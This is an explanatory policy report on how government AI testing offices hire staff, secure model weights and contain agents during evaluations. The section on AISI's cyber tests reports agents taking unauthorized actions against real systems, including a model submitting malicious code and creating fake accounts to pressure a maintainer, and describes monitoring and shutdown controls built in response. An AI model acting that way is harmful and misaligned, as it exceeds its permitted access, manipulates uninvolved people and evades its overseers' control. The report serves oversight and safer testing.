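IFP bases its cost estimate on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. IFP considers this enough for most technical staff but not for senior researchers and team leaders, whom CAISI would have to hire under special rules that allow higher pay. The House bill would limit how many "critical technical experts" the office can hire. Obernolte also proposed removing that limit, but again withdrew the amendment.

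No office can match company pay for all its staff. If a developer offers researchers $600,000, about $400,000 more than the office pays, closing the gap for 100 people would cost $40 million a year, nearly half of IFP's largest budget. Closing it for five team leaders would cost $2 million a year, which is affordable and probably worth it, because good researchers often choose a job for the people they will work with.

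Britain had some success with this approach. When Ian Hogarth, chair of the AI Security Institute (AISI), arrived in June 2023, the responsible department had one AI researcher. Within a year the institute had more than 30, by its own account. Its current leaders include Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, who between them have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and Jade Leung, who led OpenAI's governance team. AISI started with £100 million, so it could also offer them a well-funded team.

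Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes part of the difference to bureaucracy. The British government freed AISI from many of its usual procedures, and Hogarth compared it to "great startups within government". The AI Office also began with less than half as much money as AISI. At least two of its staff moved to AISI in 2025, so offices compete for staff with each other as well as with companies.

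Temporary posts can help. IFP suggests borrowing staff from other federal agencies and using a scheme that lets outside organisations lend employees to the government, though it regards both as stopgaps. A researcher who would never become a career official might agree to two years, but spending six months getting a security clearance and learning the office's systems would use up a quarter of that term. An office that relies on such posts also has to keep good records of why its tests work as they do, because the testers who know will leave.

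Staff who come to an office from a developer know where to look for problems, and those who leave for a developer may take good testing habits with them. These moves can also create conflicts of interest, so an office needs to know about a planned departure early enough to keep the tester away from the future employer's model.

CAISI's recent staff losses have had more to do with politics than pay. ABC News reports that one director was hired and fired within days in April 2026, and that the successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. An office of this size would struggle to replace three senior people at once, and higher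 salaries wouldn't solve the problem if candidates expected the job to disappear.

### When AISI's agents attacked real targets

An office that tests a model's hacking ability gives it tools and encourages it to attack, often with the developer's safeguards switched off. The office therefore has to contain the model as well as keep thieves out. In July 2026 AISI discovered that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations unconnected to the test.

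UK tests found 19 unauthorized actions by AI agents, involving models from both Anthropic and OpenAI (Abdullahi, 2026). In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

AISI had worked on containment before. In March it had published a test of whether agents can break out of a sandbox, the sealed environment they are supposed to work in, and in early July it described using frontier models to look for mistakes in the set-up of its own research platform. But these agents didn't need to break out, because AISI had given them internet access to make the test realistic. In a small number of runs, they used that access to attack real systems.

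AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before restarting them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It tightened the agents' access to the internet, began monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. Several of its teams worked on this with the National Cyber Security Centre. By 1 October, AISI had finished the first phase and could resume most of its testing.

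The pause lasted about two months. At 20 releases a year, three new models could come out in that time without the most demanding hacking tests. The pause also took staff away from other work, which would have disrupted a unit of 40 people much more than it disrupted AISI.

Monitoring tests as they run adds an ongoing cost. Long hacking tests run through the night, and someone has to be watching to stop an agent that does something wrong, because a transcript shows the problem only afterwards. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than five full-time employees once holidays are included. Software can do most of the watching, as long as a person with the authority to shut the test down is on call.

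The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) similarly advises anyone who tests agents for hacking ability to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, give it passwords that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. A September finding by AISI supports that warning. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

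### Model weights and classified tests

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer can't take the copy back. An office that holds the weights of an unreleased model therefore becomes a target for foreign intelligence services, and a developer will reasonably ask whether the office's security is as good as its own.

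The safest way for an office to protect a model's weights is not to hold them. Testers can do a lot through a connection to the developer's machines, including much of the work on a model's internal activity if the developer provides the tools. But the developer may be able to watch the testing. The EU's rules let the Commission have the developer switch off logging, though the office then has to trust that the developer has done so or be able to check.

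An office can't send secret questions about weapons to a company's ordinary servers, so for classified tests, either the model has to come to a secure government facility or the company has to build one that meets government standards. Both take time to arrange, and the staff need clearances. An office that waits for an alarming model before it starts preparing will probably be too late to test that model before release.

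An office can use existing staff and facilities elsewhere instead of building everything itself. Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, names several federally funded research centres that could assess the American classified tests, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and expense but considers both manageable. Under the proposal, government agencies would still make the final decision.

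### What to keep in-house

Few governments will pay for everything on these lists, so it helps to rank the capacities by how much it would harm an office to depend on someone else for each one.

1. **Judging evidence.** An office needs its own people who can tell a sound test from a weak one in each major risk area. Without them it can't check a developer's results, supervise a contractor or explain a score to a minister.
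2. **Controlling its own tests.** The office answers for what its agents do, so its own staff should decide what an agent can reach and when to stop it. An outside partner's faulty set-up led to the break-ins by Anthropic's models.
3. **Classified work.** This has to stay within the state or a closely tied research centre, but a security agency can host it if the testing office has cleared staff who can take part.
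4. **Legal enforcement.** The EU AI Office needs lawyers who understand the technology. AISI and CAISI need far fewer.
5. **Running tests that could decide a launch.** The office should be able to do this itself, with outside specialists to help at busy times.
6. **Building tests.** Contractors can do much of it, provided someone in the office can write the specification and find the faults.
7. **Computing and software.** An office can rent most of its computing, and it can use Inspect, AISI's testing software, for free.

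Other governments can supply some of what an office needs. Britain and the United States signed an agreement in April 2024 that covers joint tests, shared access to models and exchanges of expert staff, according to AISI. AISI has since agreed to work with Germany and Australia as well. If two offices evenly split the four risk areas in the calculation above, each would need about eight testers instead of 16.

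Offices that divided the work would also depend on each other. If Britain had left biology to the Americans, it might have had neither the models nor anyone who knew how to test them during the 17 days in September when Washington stopped companies from sharing new models. It would be safer for each office to lead in two areas and keep at least two or three specialists in the others. This would reduce the saving, but those specialists could repeat a partner's most important results and take over the testing if the partner stopped sharing.
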